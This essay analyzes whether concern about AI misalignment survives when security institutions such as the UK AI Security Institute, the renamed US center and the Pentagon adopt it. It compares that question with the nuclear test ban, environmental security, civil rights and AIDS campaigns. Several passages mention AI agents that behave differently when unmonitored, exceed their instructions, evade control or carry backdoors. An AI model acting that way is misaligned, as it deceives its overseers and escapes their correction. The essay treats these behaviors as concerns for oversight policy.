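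Regulation is probably the stage that AI safety advocates should watch most closely. A security body might adopt the word "evaluation", hire some evaluators, and then publish a standard that defines a proper evaluation. If the standard doesn't cover how models behave when unmonitored, an accredited evaluator can ignore misalignment, and a researcher who investigates it may not qualify for the contract. An advocate who could once have argued with one official about one test would then have to reopen a document that many agencies and companies had built their procedures around.

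### When opponents borrow the words

Opponents can use a movement's ideas without admitting any of its members. *How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda* (Burke and Bernstein, 2014) examines gay and lesbian politics in Vermont, where some activists sought equal rights within existing institutions such as marriage, and others, who identified with queer politics, questioned the institutions themselves. Conservative opponents of gay rights used parts of the queer argument against its purpose. For instance, a queer activist might say that the state should not favor married couples over other households. An opponent could repeat this as a reason not to let same-sex couples marry, while leaving existing marriages unchanged.

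According to Burke and Bernstein, this changed the debate so much that queer positions became hard to defend and faded from mainstream and alternative gay and lesbian media. Others have blamed moderate activists for silencing the radicals, or the movement's reliance on lawsuits. The study covers a single state, and several causes could have worked together. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a group has drifted toward a client's priorities when it stops making its most radical claims, since opponents may have made those claims unusable.

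"Safety" can be used in the same way. An official who sees AI as a race could say that mandatory trials make everyone less safe because they slow the country down. The official would keep the advocates' word and their sense of urgency but oppose their remedy. This argument can be made in good faith, since some people who worry about misalignment also believe that a rival's lead would be dangerous. "Alignment" can be used this way too, and the Pentagon's use of that word has to be judged by what it asks people to do.

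In Burke and Bernstein's case, unlike those of the TVA and the companies, the opponents never had to include the people whose words they used. Advocates who refuse every invitation from a ministry can therefore still lose control of their vocabulary. They would at least be free to object in public, which is harder for someone who works at the ministry.

### Why an institution might leave its critics alone

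The political scientist Markus Holdo questions the assumption, made in most research on co-optation, that institutions would like to absorb their critics if they could. His *Cooptation and non-cooptation* (2019) treats leaving critics independent as one of the strategies open to elites who face protest. Holdo and Bengtsson's *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* explains that critics who visibly work for an institution lose their credibility, which makes their approval worthless to it. An institution that wants to gain legitimacy from outside should therefore cooperate with critics while preserving each side's independence.

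A simple calculation shows when this works. A ministry might ask a parliamentary committee for money to put an AI agent in charge of a supply network. The committee thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is monitored. An independent reviewer would pass 95% of agents that behave consistently and mistakenly pass 20% of those that don't. If the reviewer passes this agent, the committee's confidence should rise to about 92%. If the committee knows that the ministry controls the reviewer and that the reviewer passes every agent, the committee's confidence should stay at 70%, because the approval provides no information.

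If the committee demands 90% confidence, the ministry needs the independent reviewer. It also takes a risk, because there is a 27.5% chance that the reviewer will fail the agent, after which the committee's confidence should drop to about 13%. But if the committee is content with 60%, the ministry already has its money and can only lose the program by inviting an independent review. Whether the same ministry, with the same agent, would welcome a critic therefore depends on how much confidence the committee demands.

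Holdo and Bengtsson's argument also depends on the audience noticing when an institution has captured its critics. If the committee in the calculation wrongly believes that a captured reviewer is independent, its confidence rises to 92%, and the ministry runs no risk of a bad result. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely, because a committee that cannot read the reviewer's reports or see who edited them has to take the reviewer's independence on trust. Institutions with classified programs may therefore prefer critics who only look independent.

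The argument probably applies best to bodies that regularly have to persuade outsiders. AISI needs access to AI companies' models and needs other governments to take its findings seriously, so it has reason to protect its reputation for candor. In 2026 it published an account of its own failed test conditions, which a body that cared only about avoiding embarrassment would have kept to itself. An intelligence agency that builds a tool for its own analysts has fewer people to convince.

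Taking people in and controlling them are also separate decisions. A ministry can employ a safety researcher and protect their right to publish, or control an outside organization through a contract. Where people work is therefore weak evidence of whether they have been captured.

### Co-optation or compromise?

Some scholars object to describing activists as co-opted because it implies that they are no longer authentic. These scholars argue that this is a moral judgment in the language of social science, and that it may have little to do with how activists experience politics. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) disagrees with those who respond to this objection by keeping morality out of the analysis. Activists themselves use moral terms and assign responsibility when they talk about co-optation, so a description that leaves this out misses part of their experience. Guevara Fino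 proposes the term moral authenticity for the importance people place on acting like the kind of person they aspire to be.

This reply works well for the individual. A safety researcher in a defense ministry can reasonably ask whether she is still doing what she came to do, but her feelings do not show what the ministry did with the concern. She might feel compromised after winning a valuable change, or proud of a program that has no effect. The objection is a good reason to treat the two questions separately, and to look for evidence about the ministry that does not depend on judging her character.

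In a compromise, both sides give something up, so the first evidence to look for is what the institution planned to do before it met the advocates. Suppose a ministry accepts 16 of its AI advisory panel's 20 recommendations. Fifteen of the 20 concerned vetting and access controls that the ministry had already budgeted for, and it accepted all of those. The other five would have delayed a system or limited its use, and it accepted one. The 80% acceptance rate overstates the panel's influence, because only that one recommendation shows the ministry changing its plans. A researcher would need the ministry's earlier budgets and plans to identify it.

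A ministry may have had good reasons to reject the other four recommendations. Perhaps an engineer showed that one test could not detect what the panel was worried about, or that a cheaper limit would work as well. If the ministry replied to each recommendation in writing, outsiders could tell whether it had such reasons or just found the recommendation inconvenient. A record of what the advocates still disagree with would also help. Advocates who have compromised can normally say what they did not get, whereas an institution that has co-opted them may present its own program as everything they asked for.

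The most informative evidence comes from cases where a concern conflicts with something the institution wants. If an evaluator finds that an agent misbehaves when unmonitored, and the ministry delays a deployment it badly wants, it has made a real sacrifice in response to the concern. If it thanks the evaluator but deploys anyway, co-optation is the better description. Where no finding has threatened a deployment, there is no way to tell from the evidence whether the ministry takes the concern seriously or has co-opted it, and it would be unfair to assume co-optation. The decline of the Australian programs suggests checking again after a change of leadership or a budget cut, because the companies had looked committed until their commitments became expensive.

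### What a security host will probably keep

An institution most easily keeps the parts of a concern that some of its staff already defend. Guarding model weights gives counterintelligence staff more of the work they were hired to do. Vetting suppliers suits the security office, and extra trials suit the engineers. When someone questions the cost, these staff can explain how the work serves the mission. A remedy that restrains the institution has fewer defenders inside. An evaluator's power to stop a deployment, or a rule that AI agents may not perform a certain task, takes discretion away from the officials who would have to approve it.

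A security host will therefore probably keep the word, whether "safety", "alignment" or "assurance", and the parts of the concern that fit its existing mandate, but drop the remedies that would restrain it. The word is likely to last longest because keeping it requires almost no change and reassures outsiders. Its meaning may also shift, so an institution can use "alignment" for years without referring to the cause advocates meant by it. A host may willingly fund research into misalignment as long as the results are advisory, but lose interest when someone proposes that a bad result should block a purchase.

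The restraints should last longer where the host institution needs something that advocates can withhold, or where a legislature, an ally or a supplier can refuse to cooperate unless there is an independent review. Elsewhere, even one well-documented case of a defense or intelligence body giving its evaluators the power to stop a deployment, letting them use it over a fault that involved no adversary, and keeping that power in place under the next leadership would count heavily against the prediction.

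## What happened to earlier movements that adopted security language?

If security institutions keep a movement's vocabulary but drop whatever would restrain them, the same should have happened to earlier movements that used security language. Four such movements are well documented: the scientists who sought a ban on nuclear tests, American environmentalists in the 1990s, civil rights advocates in the early Cold War, and the people who presented HIV/AIDS as a threat to international security. The prediction fits the environmentalists well, the scientists and civil rights advocates fairly well, and the AIDS campaign badly.

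### The scientists who wanted a test ban

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1954 an American test was nearly twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member. By 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk. The historian Paul Boyer writes in *From Activism to Apathy* that scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukemia and genetic damage. Campaigners demanded an end to all tests to stop the fallout and slow the arms race.

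Scientists who advised President Eisenhower defended a nuclear test ban on military grounds. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes an early 1958 panel, chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, which reported that the United States would soon lead the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would leave the country with an advantage. In *Crucified on a Cross of Atoms* (2011), the historian Paul Rubinson argues that moral concerns motivated these scientists, but that they had to support the nuclear deterrent to influence policy. A reader of Leicht's essay on renaming AI safety quoted this argument as a parallel.

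According to Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, the government questioned the loyalty of some scientists who gave moral reasons for ending the arms race. Rubinson's later book, *Redefining Science*, adds that officials dismissed such reasons as "emotional" and unscientific. But when scientists gave technical reasons, the government promoted the views of other scientists who had technical objections. The best known was Edward Teller, who argued that the Soviets could cheat on a test ban by muffling underground explosions.

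The dispute over cheating was mainly about how many inspections the Soviets would allow. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. If inspectors had picked tremors at random, five secret tests would have had about a 67% chance of drawing at least one inspection. With the three inspections the Soviets usually offered, the chance was about 14%. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five inspections, which would have raised the chance to 23%. The governments also disagreed about how the inspectors would work, and the talks on a full ban failed.

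These odds mattered a great deal to someone who feared that the Soviets would catch up, but little to someone who worried only about fallout, because a small explosion deep underground normally puts little radiation into the air. By defending the ban as good for American security, the scientists accepted a standard that Teller could use against it.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to keep testing everywhere, accepted it after the White House agreed to their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Burr and Montford call the treaty an important public health success and cite a government study that tentatively linked the fallout of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths.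 They also say it made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons. A treaty against all nuclear explosions did not open for signature until 1996, and the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that the Senate rejected it in 1999.

*Containing science* describes the Cold War as a "consistent defeat" for dissenting scientists. That seems right about disarmament but too harsh about fallout, since the three governments did stop the tests that were contaminating milk.

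Security language only partly explains why the treaty was narrower. Khrushchev also hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. Public fear of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis and Kennedy's worry about a Chinese bomb also pushed toward an agreement. The scientists' arguments probably mattered most in 1958, when they helped persuade Eisenhower to suspend tests. After the treaty, activism gave way to apathy, as Boyer's title suggests. People who had marched over fallout in milk had less reason to march against underground tests in Nevada.

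Some insiders did return to the larger concern. Jerome Wiesner had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had run weapons research at the Pentagon. Their *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964) argued that the arms race was giving both sides more military power but less security, and that this problem had no technical solution. They used the word "security" to attack the arms race itself, which suggests that security language does not always narrow an argument. It may have helped that both men had left those posts by then.

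The scientists' influence also depended on whether presidents wanted to hear from them. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how the adviser George Kistiakowsky, who opposed the Vietnam War, helped design an electronic barrier that he hoped would shorten it. He resigned after military leaders used the work for the opposite purpose. When a few advisers publicly opposed President Nixon's plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner, Nixon dismantled the whole advisory system.

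### Environmental security in Washington

At the end of the Cold War, environmentalists such as Lester Brown and Jessica Tuchman Mathews proposed redefining national security to include environmental threats. Senator Al Gore called for a "strategic environment initiative", modeling the name on that of President Reagan's missile defense program. They wanted governments to take climate change and deforestation as seriously as Soviet missiles, and to spend accordingly.

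In 1990 the political scientist Daniel Deudney warned against treating environmental damage as a national security issue. He argued that military threats are usually intentional, while environmental damage is mostly a side effect of things people do for other reasons, a distinction that applies almost word for word to misalignment. He also doubted that environmental damage would cause many wars, and thought that appeals to nationalism would weaken the sense of a shared world that environmentalists needed. CNAS (2009), a Washington defense think tank, summarizes the conflict as military balancing, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, versus environmental work, in which everyone can gain. Deudney did accept some links between security and the environment, since preparing for war causes pollution and uses money that could go to environmental restoration.

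The Clinton administration adopted the language anyway. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the administration created a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council, an office for environmental security at the Pentagon and an under secretary for global affairs at the State Department. The new offices did useful work. The Pentagon's office cleaned up polluted bases and worked with Norway and Russia on radioactive waste from Russian submarines. Environmental scientists gained access to spy satellite images.

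None of this did much to reduce American emissions. Officials focused mainly on how scarcity might cause conflict in poor countries, which shifted attention from American consumption to foreign instability. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or spare developing countries from commitments. At the Kyoto climate talks that December, American negotiators, with the Pentagon's encouragement, got other governments to leave emissions from multilateral military operations out of national totals.

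Rita Floyd interviewed former officials for *Security and the Environment* (2010). She concluded that environmental security policy had mainly benefited the national security establishment, which needed new work after the Cold War, and that it had vanished from the government's agenda by the end of George W. Bush's presidency. The National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997) reports that critics already feared the new language was a ploy to win budgets, and that armies would militarize the environment before environmentalists could make security greener. The Cato Institute's *Green Wars* objected that the government was turning social problems into security threats with little public debate.

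Industry opposition and the cost of cutting emissions explain the Senate vote well enough, and the companies that promised in business language to act on climate change retreated too, so the United States' failure to cut emissions can't be attributed to security language. That language probably did determine what the new offices worked on. It also helps explain why they were easy to close, since a Pentagon office has to be justified by its contribution to defense.

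### Civil rights and the Soviet audience

Carol Anderson's *Eyes Off the Prize* (2003) describes how, after the Second World War, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) sought human rights for Black Americans, including decent education, housing, health care and work, as well as an end to legal segregation. In 1947 it took a petition, drafted under the leadership of W. E. B. Du Bois, to the United Nations. Soviet delegates welcomed the petition, which made it a political liability in Washington. Eleanor Roosevelt, who sat on the NAACP's board and represented the United States at the UN, opposed a hearing. The NAACP dismissed Du Bois the following year, and its leaders increasingly limited their demands to legal equality.

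They had a strong security argument for that narrower goal. Segregation gave Soviet propagandists true stories to tell in Asia and Africa, where the United States wanted allies. Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that officials came to agree. In a 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to consider the world struggle between freedom and tyranny. The brief included a statement by the secretary of state on how discrimination hurt the country abroad. After the court ruled against segregation in 1954, the government's Voice of America quickly broadcast the news around the world.

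The Soviets were an audience that benefited from American segregation, which gave Washington a reason to correct it. This was an unusual role for an adversary, because the Soviets had not caused the problem and counterintelligence could not have ended it. AI safety advocates could similarly argue to a defense ministry that if its own AI agents misbehave, allies will not trust its systems and rivals will gain.

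But a government worried about its reputation can also try to improve its image without changing its conduct. The State Department distributed pamphlets about racial progress and denied passports to Du Bois and the singer Paul Robeson, who criticized the United States abroad. The *Brown* decision improved the country's image before it integrated many schools. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. An agency embarrassed by its AI agents could likewise fix the problem by retraining them or hide it by classifying the incident reports.

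Congress passed strong laws in 1964 and 1965, after mass protests had made segregation impossible to ignore at home. Dudziak treats the Cold War as one cause among several, which helped reform but limited what reformers could safely ask for. Anderson puts more weight on what was lost. In her account, anticommunists and Southern politicians made economic and social rights sound like a Soviet plot, and the NAACP's leaders stopped pursuing them to protect the organization. Security language was partly a defense against that pressure, so it is hard to say how much of the loss it caused. Anderson's later book, *Bourgeois Radicals* (2014), shows that the NAACP kept fighting colonialism abroad, so it had not confined itself to American courtrooms.

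### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a health problem as a threat to peace and security. Vice President Al Gore chaired the meeting. Activists and health officials had long demanded prevention, affordable treatment and protection from discrimination. Those making the security case added that the epidemic was weakening armies and spreading through peacekeeping forces, and that it might bring down governments. In July the council passed a resolution that dealt mainly with peacekeepers.

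Stefan Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006) describes the dangers of treating the disease as a security threat. Security language might shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with the virus. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because they matter most to the state's survival. Aid would depend on national interest, and could shrink if the threat turned out to be smaller than donors thought. Talk of an overwhelming threat might also undo years of work to reduce stigma. Elbe weighs these dangers against the attention and money that security language could bring, and calls the choice an ethical dilemma.

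Funding to fight AIDS in poorer countries grew from less than $2 billion in 2001 to nearly $16 billion in 2009, according to UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS program. In 2003 President Bush announced PEPFAR, a five-year, $15 billion program that the American government credits with saving some 25 million lives. Most of the people it treated were civilians. If security language produced even a small part of these gains, it did more good than many movements achieve.

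It is difficult to tell how large a part security language played in the growth of AIDS funding. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a year of combination treatment for $350, when patients in rich countries were paying more than $10,000, and mass treatment in Africa suddenly looked possible. Activists had campaigned for years, and American evangelicals had taken up the cause. President Bush described his AIDS plan in moral terms, as "a work of mercy". By 2006 researchers such as Alan Whiteside and Alex de Waal were questioning the evidence that AIDS was severely weakening African armies, but funding continued to grow. If donors had been paying mainly to prevent military collapse, those doubts should have hurt funding more.

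This case is also evidence that security institutions can take on threats with no human enemy behind them, since a virus has no intentions. Armies had some advantages with AIDS that they lack with misalignment. They have medical corps, they have always lost soldiers to disease, and a blood test shows who is infected. Perhaps more important, the Security Council drew attention to AIDS but did not have to treat anyone. Health ministries, UNAIDS and later the Global Fund decided what to do and kept naming the virus as the cause.

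### The survival test across the four cases

The table applies the survival test to each movement, replacing misalignment with the movement's original cause. The test ban has two rows because its supporters had two concerns, and the outcomes differed.

| Concern | Cause still named? | Remedy aimed at it? | Means and authority? | What was dropped | Effect of security language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
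| Fallout | Yes | Yes, no more tests in the atmosphere | Yes, a treaty, though France and China stayed out | Little | Some; public fear probably did more |
| Nuclear arms race | Partly | No, testing moved underground | No | A ban on all tests | Made verification decisive, but Soviet secrecy mattered too |
| Environmental damage | Seldom the American share of it | Mostly no, apart from cleaning up bases | Offices with no power over emissions | Cuts in American emissions | Decided what the offices did; probably not why emissions went uncut |
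| Racial inequality | Yes for legal segregation | Yes for legal segregation | Yes, but mainly after 1963 | Economic and social rights | Helped, alongside lawsuits and protest |
| HIV/AIDS | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly in health agencies | Little | Won attention; its share of the money is unclear |

In the two clearest successes, civil rights and AIDS, defense and intelligence bodies lent the cause importance, but courts, the Justice Department and health agencies applied the remedy. Environmental security did worst, and a large share of its new work went to the Pentagon. Who applied the remedy may explain the difference. The campaign against nuclear fallout fits this explanation less well because its remedy directly restricted the nuclear weapons establishment, although it still allowed testing underground.

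Four cases are too few to establish how often security language leads a movement to lose its larger aims. Three of these movements lost a major demand and one mostly did not. Even if the four had been drawn at random from all movements that tried such language, the true share that lost a major demand could plausibly be almost anywhere from a quarter to nearly all. With a share of a quarter, three or more of the four would have lost one about 5% of the time, and with a share near 100%, a draw with one exception would be unlikely but possible.

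These cases are also not a random sample. Scholars wrote about them because the bargain between the movement and the state was interesting, and all four prominently involve Washington. Groups that appealed to national security and got no reply probably had no books written about them. Movements that never use security language also lose major demands, and half of Gamson's 53 challenging groups won nothing. The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. AIDS is a counterexample to the claim that security language always destroys a movement's original concern, and the environmental offices show that a new title and a budget are not enough to preserve it.

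The campaign against landmines is a useful comparison because it moved its issue out of military terms. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) explains how activists, doctors and the Red Cross redefined mines from an ordinary weapon into a humanitarian disaster that maimed farmers and children long after a war. They connected mines to older rules against indiscriminate weapons and made governments justify keeping them. The Red Cross also addressed the military argument by publishing a study, endorsed by retired officers, that questioned how useful mines were. In 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that banned antipersonnel mines outright, as the campaign had originally demanded. Avoiding security language protected that demand for almost three decades, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, did not sign, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began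 to withdraw in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

### Sears on national and common security

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, made a broader claim in a dissertation he completed shortly before his death in March 2023. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its summary. Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilization. He argued that two stories compete whenever such a danger appears. In one, humanity is under threat and states must restrain themselves together, while in the other, a rival threatens the nation, which must stay ahead. When the second story prevails among the great powers, they fear their rivals more than the danger.

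Macrosecuritization is scholars' term for presenting an issue as a threat to something larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity. Sears studied three attempts: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what leaders believed about the threat. The biological weapons case shows that presenting a threat as common to all can win formal agreement, although the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a huge weapons program.

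The test ban fits this account less well. Kennedy wanted a treaty partly to keep China from getting the bomb, and Khrushchev seems to have wanted to isolate China politically. Their reasons were national, but the treaty left children around the world with less strontium in their milk. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that national and human survival are often linked, and that ignoring human survival will eventually defeat national survival. National framing may do least harm when a remedy gives every rival something it wants.

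Other scholars explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look to ideas about time, since calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but adds self-interest as a factor. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* explains that people alive today enjoy most of the benefits of nuclear deterrence, while later generations bear much of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a president would face a risk of about 4% over a four-year term, but the risk over a century would be about 63%. A leader could accept that risk even without fearing any rival more than the bomb.

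Sears also approved of security language as long as it was used to protect everyone. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a policy with that aim would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Emergency powers can still do harm when the emergency threatens everyone, and a world body that could stop any dangerous AI project would need a great deal of power over people who had done nothing wrong.

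### The argument over *Situational Awareness*

In July 2024, Deogin's forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* applied Sears's theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay that presented advanced AI as a contest between the United States and China. Deogin (2024) counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, and three described a race with China. Deogin argued that if enough officials believed the essay, they would start such a race.

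One reader of the essay pointed out that Aschenbrenner believed researchers could make superintelligent AI safe within months, so a lead of a year or two would leave time for it. Deogin replied that security establishments are bad at noticing that they are ahead. The United States carried on with the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and later feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Deogin also thought the race itself was dangerous, because a rival with nuclear weapons might attack if it believed that American AI would soon make those weapons useless.

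Deogin wrote that the victory of national framing was "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears defines partly as a response too weak to remove the danger. One critic objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Deogin admitted that the wording was poor and the definition slippery, and could imagine states acting effectively even if macrosecuritization failed.

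The concession matters, but researchers could still test the factual claim that remains. They would have to judge which story prevailed in each case before looking at the outcome, then measure the danger separately, in tons of fallout or numbers of warheads. Otherwise they may be tempted to call any success a victory for the common story. Deogin's list of partial successes includes the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which also protected the position of the states that already had them, so a different researcher could classify it under national interest.

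The same critic made a more practical objection, that political opposition to sensible measures was so strong, especially among Republicans who associated AI safety with "wokeness", that only national security officials might overcome it. The critic asked what the alternative to Aschenbrenner's plan was if neither a pause nor a common framing was likely. Deogin suggested the unglamorous work already under way on technical standards, tests and international reports, which needs no emergency, and thought that Republicans cared about more than national security.

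Neither side settled the question. The critic's objection does not refute Sears, because a strategy can be dangerous and still be the only one available. But Sears's record of failed common framings gives little encouragement to people who want to try another. Deogin's reply is stronger where modest measures would be enough, and weaker if AI develops too fast for standards bodies to keep up.

The critic wanted outreach to security officials but expected it to lead more or less inevitably to a crash program to build superintelligence, which the critic did not want. The atomic scientists' experience partly supports that fear, because once the government had the bomb, it pushed aside many of those who favored international control. The response to AIDS is the best reason to doubt that such an outcome is inevitable, because doctors stayed in charge after the UN Security Council took up the disease.

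## Has concern about misalignment survived in security institutions so far?

Concern about misalignment has survived in security institutions through research and official warnings, but it has put almost no limits on what anyone may deploy. By December 2026, British and American officials had both described AI agents that exceed their instructions with no enemy involved, and Britain was funding research on how to prevent this. No public record shows a security institution giving its evaluators the power to block a model because of how it behaves. The American government forced two models off the market in June 2026, but its order concerned who could use them.

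### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and every danger it listed involved people misusing AI. Kyle created a team on criminal misuse and arranged closer work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, but said the institute's work "won't change".

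Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The letter made mostly the same points until its last main paragraph, which added a danger that involves no adversary. He warned there that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and credited this warning to an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

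AISI gave the problem more attention than its place in the letter suggests. Soon after the renaming, it opened a fund for research on how people can monitor autonomous AI systems and intervene, the technology news site DIGIT reported. It then launched the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in computing credits. At the launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told DIGIT that misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control. Narayan, a junior minister, told Parliament that AISI was studying whether models could evade control and how prone they were to "misaligned actions" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

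The project has up to £27 million to distribute. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of that comes from OpenAI, so a company whose models the research might criticize provides about a fifth of the money. The sum is also small compared with Britain's other spending on AI. In a House of Lords debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister put the government's investment in domestic AI companies and hardware at £1.6 billion, about 60 times as much.

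Kyle did end AISI's focus on bias and freedom of speech, which he left to other programs in his department. Like misalignment, bias can arise in a model without anyone attacking it or wanting it to be biased. AISI kept working on misalignment, so the lack of an adversary can't alone explain why it dropped bias. Bias was also a partisan subject in Washington, and Kyle wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious dangers.

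The research then survived a change of leadership, the kind of event that had ended many of the corporate climate programs in Australia. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. That month the government abolished the technology ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). In late November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to him about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In a judgment close to the advocates' own diagnosis, they said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls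 for global action* (2026).

AISI passes the first two checks of the survival test because it names misalignment and funds remedies aimed at it. It only half passes the third. It has money and skilled staff, and the minister in the Lords said it had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But it depends on companies to cooperate and cannot stop a release.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological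 and chemical weapons, and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. The statement does not mention alignment or loss of control.

Lutnick asked CAISI to look for back doors and "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by adversaries. Many tests for hidden behavior would work equally well on American models, so limiting the request to adversaries' systems left out much of the problem. An advocacy group was more hopeful. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

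By the fall of 2026, officials had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. Closeness to a head of government evidently has different effects, since in Britain it led the prime minister to publish the AISI directors' warning, while in Washington it coincided with the center no longer publishing its research.

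### What does the Pentagon mean by "alignment"?

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment.

An AI researcher would take Hegseth to mean that models may not do what their makers and users intend. This is the natural reading in a document about AI, and it would make the sentence a rare admission by a defense ministry that the problem exists. But in offices, "alignment" also means getting every department to agree before anyone acts. Hegseth uses related words twice elsewhere in the memorandum, both times about policies that should match, and the surrounding passage is about adoption rates and how quickly projects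 complete each work cycle. An official could reasonably read the sentence as advice not to wait for consensus.

Hegseth also objects to models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving truthful answers, and to suppliers' rules that limit lawful military uses. He worries that a model will serve values its users did not choose. By this reference's definition, that could be misalignment from the user's point of view, but Hegseth blames developers for giving the model those values on purpose, while advocates worry about aims that nobody gave it.

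Hegseth's instructions are the same in each case, so the choice of reading affects only the first check. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they slow fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which is a primary criterion for buying them. The department will measure how fast projects deploy AI and how much people use it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the strategy and its companion documents as a "wartime-speed" agenda, so suppliers probably understand that speed is a priority.

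Hegseth gives no figures for either risk and applies one ranking to different tasks, though it could be right for some and wrong for others. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of a serious misalignment fault, and a month of testing would catch half of such faults. That month has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. A fault in a model that drafts routine letters may not be that harmful, but a fault in an agent that helps plan attacks easily could be. One of the seven leading projects in the strategy develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

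The strategy also contains a precedent that advocates could use. Hegseth ordered a benchmark for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made the results a primary criterion for purchases. The department is evidently willing to reject a model for its behavior, at least when its leaders object to that behavior. It could in principle add a test of whether an agent acts differently when unmonitored. A classified annex may contain stricter rules for some projects, but the public strategy fails the second and third checks and may fail the first.

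### Who may have the model?

Officials in Washington spent months debating how advanced models could help hackers, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that President Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken the country's technological lead. He signed an order on June 2, 2026.

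Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the central decision of which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks. The director bases this decision on a classified assessment of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

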